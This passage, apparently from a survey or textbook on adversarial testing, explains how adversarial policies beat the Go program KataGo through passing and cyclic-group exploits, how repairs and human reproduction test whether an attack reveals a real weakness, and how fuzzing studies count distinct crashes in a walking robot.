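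The failure is real but has limited practical importance. It would not occur under human scoring, and the attacker could no longer exploit KataGo once the program examined 32 positions per move.

### Hand-written attacks and a repair

The researchers wrote four simple attackers by hand to find out whether the learned attacker had learned anything complicated. One played random legal moves, one played random moves near the edge of the board, one laid stones in a spiral from the edge inward, and one mirrored KataGo's moves. Each also passed whenever passing would win.

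The edge attack did best, winning 45 percent of its games as white against KataGo without search. The hand-written attacks usually needed the 6.5 extra points that white receives for moving second, and they almost never won as black. The trained attacker won with either color, often by more than 50 points, so training had made it considerably stronger. However, the random and edge attacks won every game against a much earlier version of KataGo without search, so finding that version's weakness didn't require a learned attacker.

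The researchers then tested whether passing was the cause by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory the opponent could never take. The trained attacker lost all 1,600 games against the modified program.

The repair left KataGo's normal strength almost unchanged. Without search, the repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. This matters because an attack might also stop working if a repair completely changed the target's play, and the result would then be weak evidence of the cause.

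The repair did introduce a new weakness. In some positions, called *seki*, neither player can safely move, and the right choice is to pass. The repaired program usually could not pass, so it had to make a losing move. One new attacker learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the repaired program but lost to the original, which shows that the weakness came from the repair.

### The cyclic attack

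The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and this one learned the group-capturing attack. The group KataGo loses is a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at 99 percent until just before the capture.

The researchers ran the attack against both the repaired program and the original to check whether it depended on the repair. With 4,096 visits per move, the repaired program lost 95.7 percent of games and the original lost 97.3 percent, so the weakness was already in KataGo before the repair.

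Without further training, the attacker also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker still planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People could carry out the attack more reliably. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest bot then available on a public Go server. The player also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others later used the same strategy against several more programs.

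The attacker that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. If it won by playing better Go, it would beat amateurs too, so these losses are good evidence that it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo.

### Tests of cause

The Go experiments suggest a general way to check an attack. An attack shows a real weakness if the target fails because of some feature of the situation, such as a ring of stones. The target should then fail again when that feature reappears and less often when it is absent. Each test below rules out a different alternative explanation.

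| Test | What it can rule out | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the attack, including with new random seeds | A lucky episode or an error in the record | A faulty judge or simulator may repeat its mistake |
| Remove the suspected cause | A different feature caused the failure | The removal may change something else too |
| Repair the target | The target would have lost anyway | The repair may weaken the target or add a flaw |
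| Try the attack on other targets | A quirk of one program or test setup | A real weakness may exist in only one target |
| Have a person reproduce it | Dependence on one exact sequence of inputs | People cannot carry out every attack |

A replay should use separate scoring code if possible, since the baseline's own code in the MORLOT experiments would have missed the same collisions again.

If an attacker wins with probability $p_1$ when the suspected cause is present and $p_0$ after it is removed or repaired, the cause accounts for $p_1-p_0$ of the attacker's win rate. For the passing attack, $p_1$ was 99.9 percent. The attacker won none of 1,600 games after the repair, so $p_0$ is below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Passing therefore explains practically all of the wins. Gleave and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they hid the blocker from the runner.

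Sometimes the suspected cause is already absent from some of the attacker's games. The cyclic attacker forms its rings against KataGo only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it wins only on those boards. This fits the explanation that the rings cause the wins, but it is weaker evidence than a repair, because a smaller board also changes the game in other ways.

Successful transfer to other targets is good evidence that a weakness is general, but an attack that fails to transfer may still have found a real weakness and only need adjusting. As the passing attacker continued training against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against an earlier version fell to about 22 percent. The hand-written attacks showed that the earlier version also had a passing weakness, but the attacker had become specialized in beating the latest one.

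For games and chatbots, an attack is especially convincing evidence of a real weakness if a person can reproduce it. A person cannot copy a perturbation to thousands of pixels, so researchers have to rely on the other tests for image classifiers.

### Counting distinct weaknesses

The passing attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games in one test, and all or nearly all of those wins came from one weakness. The edge attack looked different on the board, but the same repair stopped both attacks. The number of successes measures how reliably an attacker can make the target fail, and it can be large even if the target has only one flaw.

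Kang and colleagues count slightly different crashes separately on the grounds that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons. For example, it may misjudge the distance in one case and react too slowly in the other. That can happen, but two nearly identical crashes will more often have the same cause.

They group similar crashes by reducing each crash's starting conditions or path to a few numbers and running a clustering algorithm on the results. They choose the number of groups using a score that compares how close each crash is to its own group and to the nearest other group. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes fell into only 13 groups by path, on average.

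Such numbers are approximate. The score needs at least two groups to compare, so a result of 2 may mean that all the crashes are alike. Similar paths can also have different causes. Kang and colleagues examined a few crashes in detail and found that those in one group were forward falls from an unstable stance, while those in another were backward falls. This is encouraging, but "falls backward" describes a crash without explaining its cause.

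Repairing the target is a better way to find out whether crashes share a cause. If training on one set of crashes also prevents another set, the two sets probably share a cause. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the crashes from each method, then ran all the methods again. The table shows how the number of crashes changed after four of these repairs.

| Crashes used for the repair | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
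|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |

After the QDFuzz repair, random testing and MDPFuzz found more crashes than before, so the repair had either moved the weakness or created new ones. When each repair was tested only with the method that had found its training crashes, QDFuzz's was the best of the four. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number found by every method in the study, by 2.0 to 79.5 percent, although SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes before the repair, compared with 804 for CureFuzz and 8,952 for MDPFuzz.
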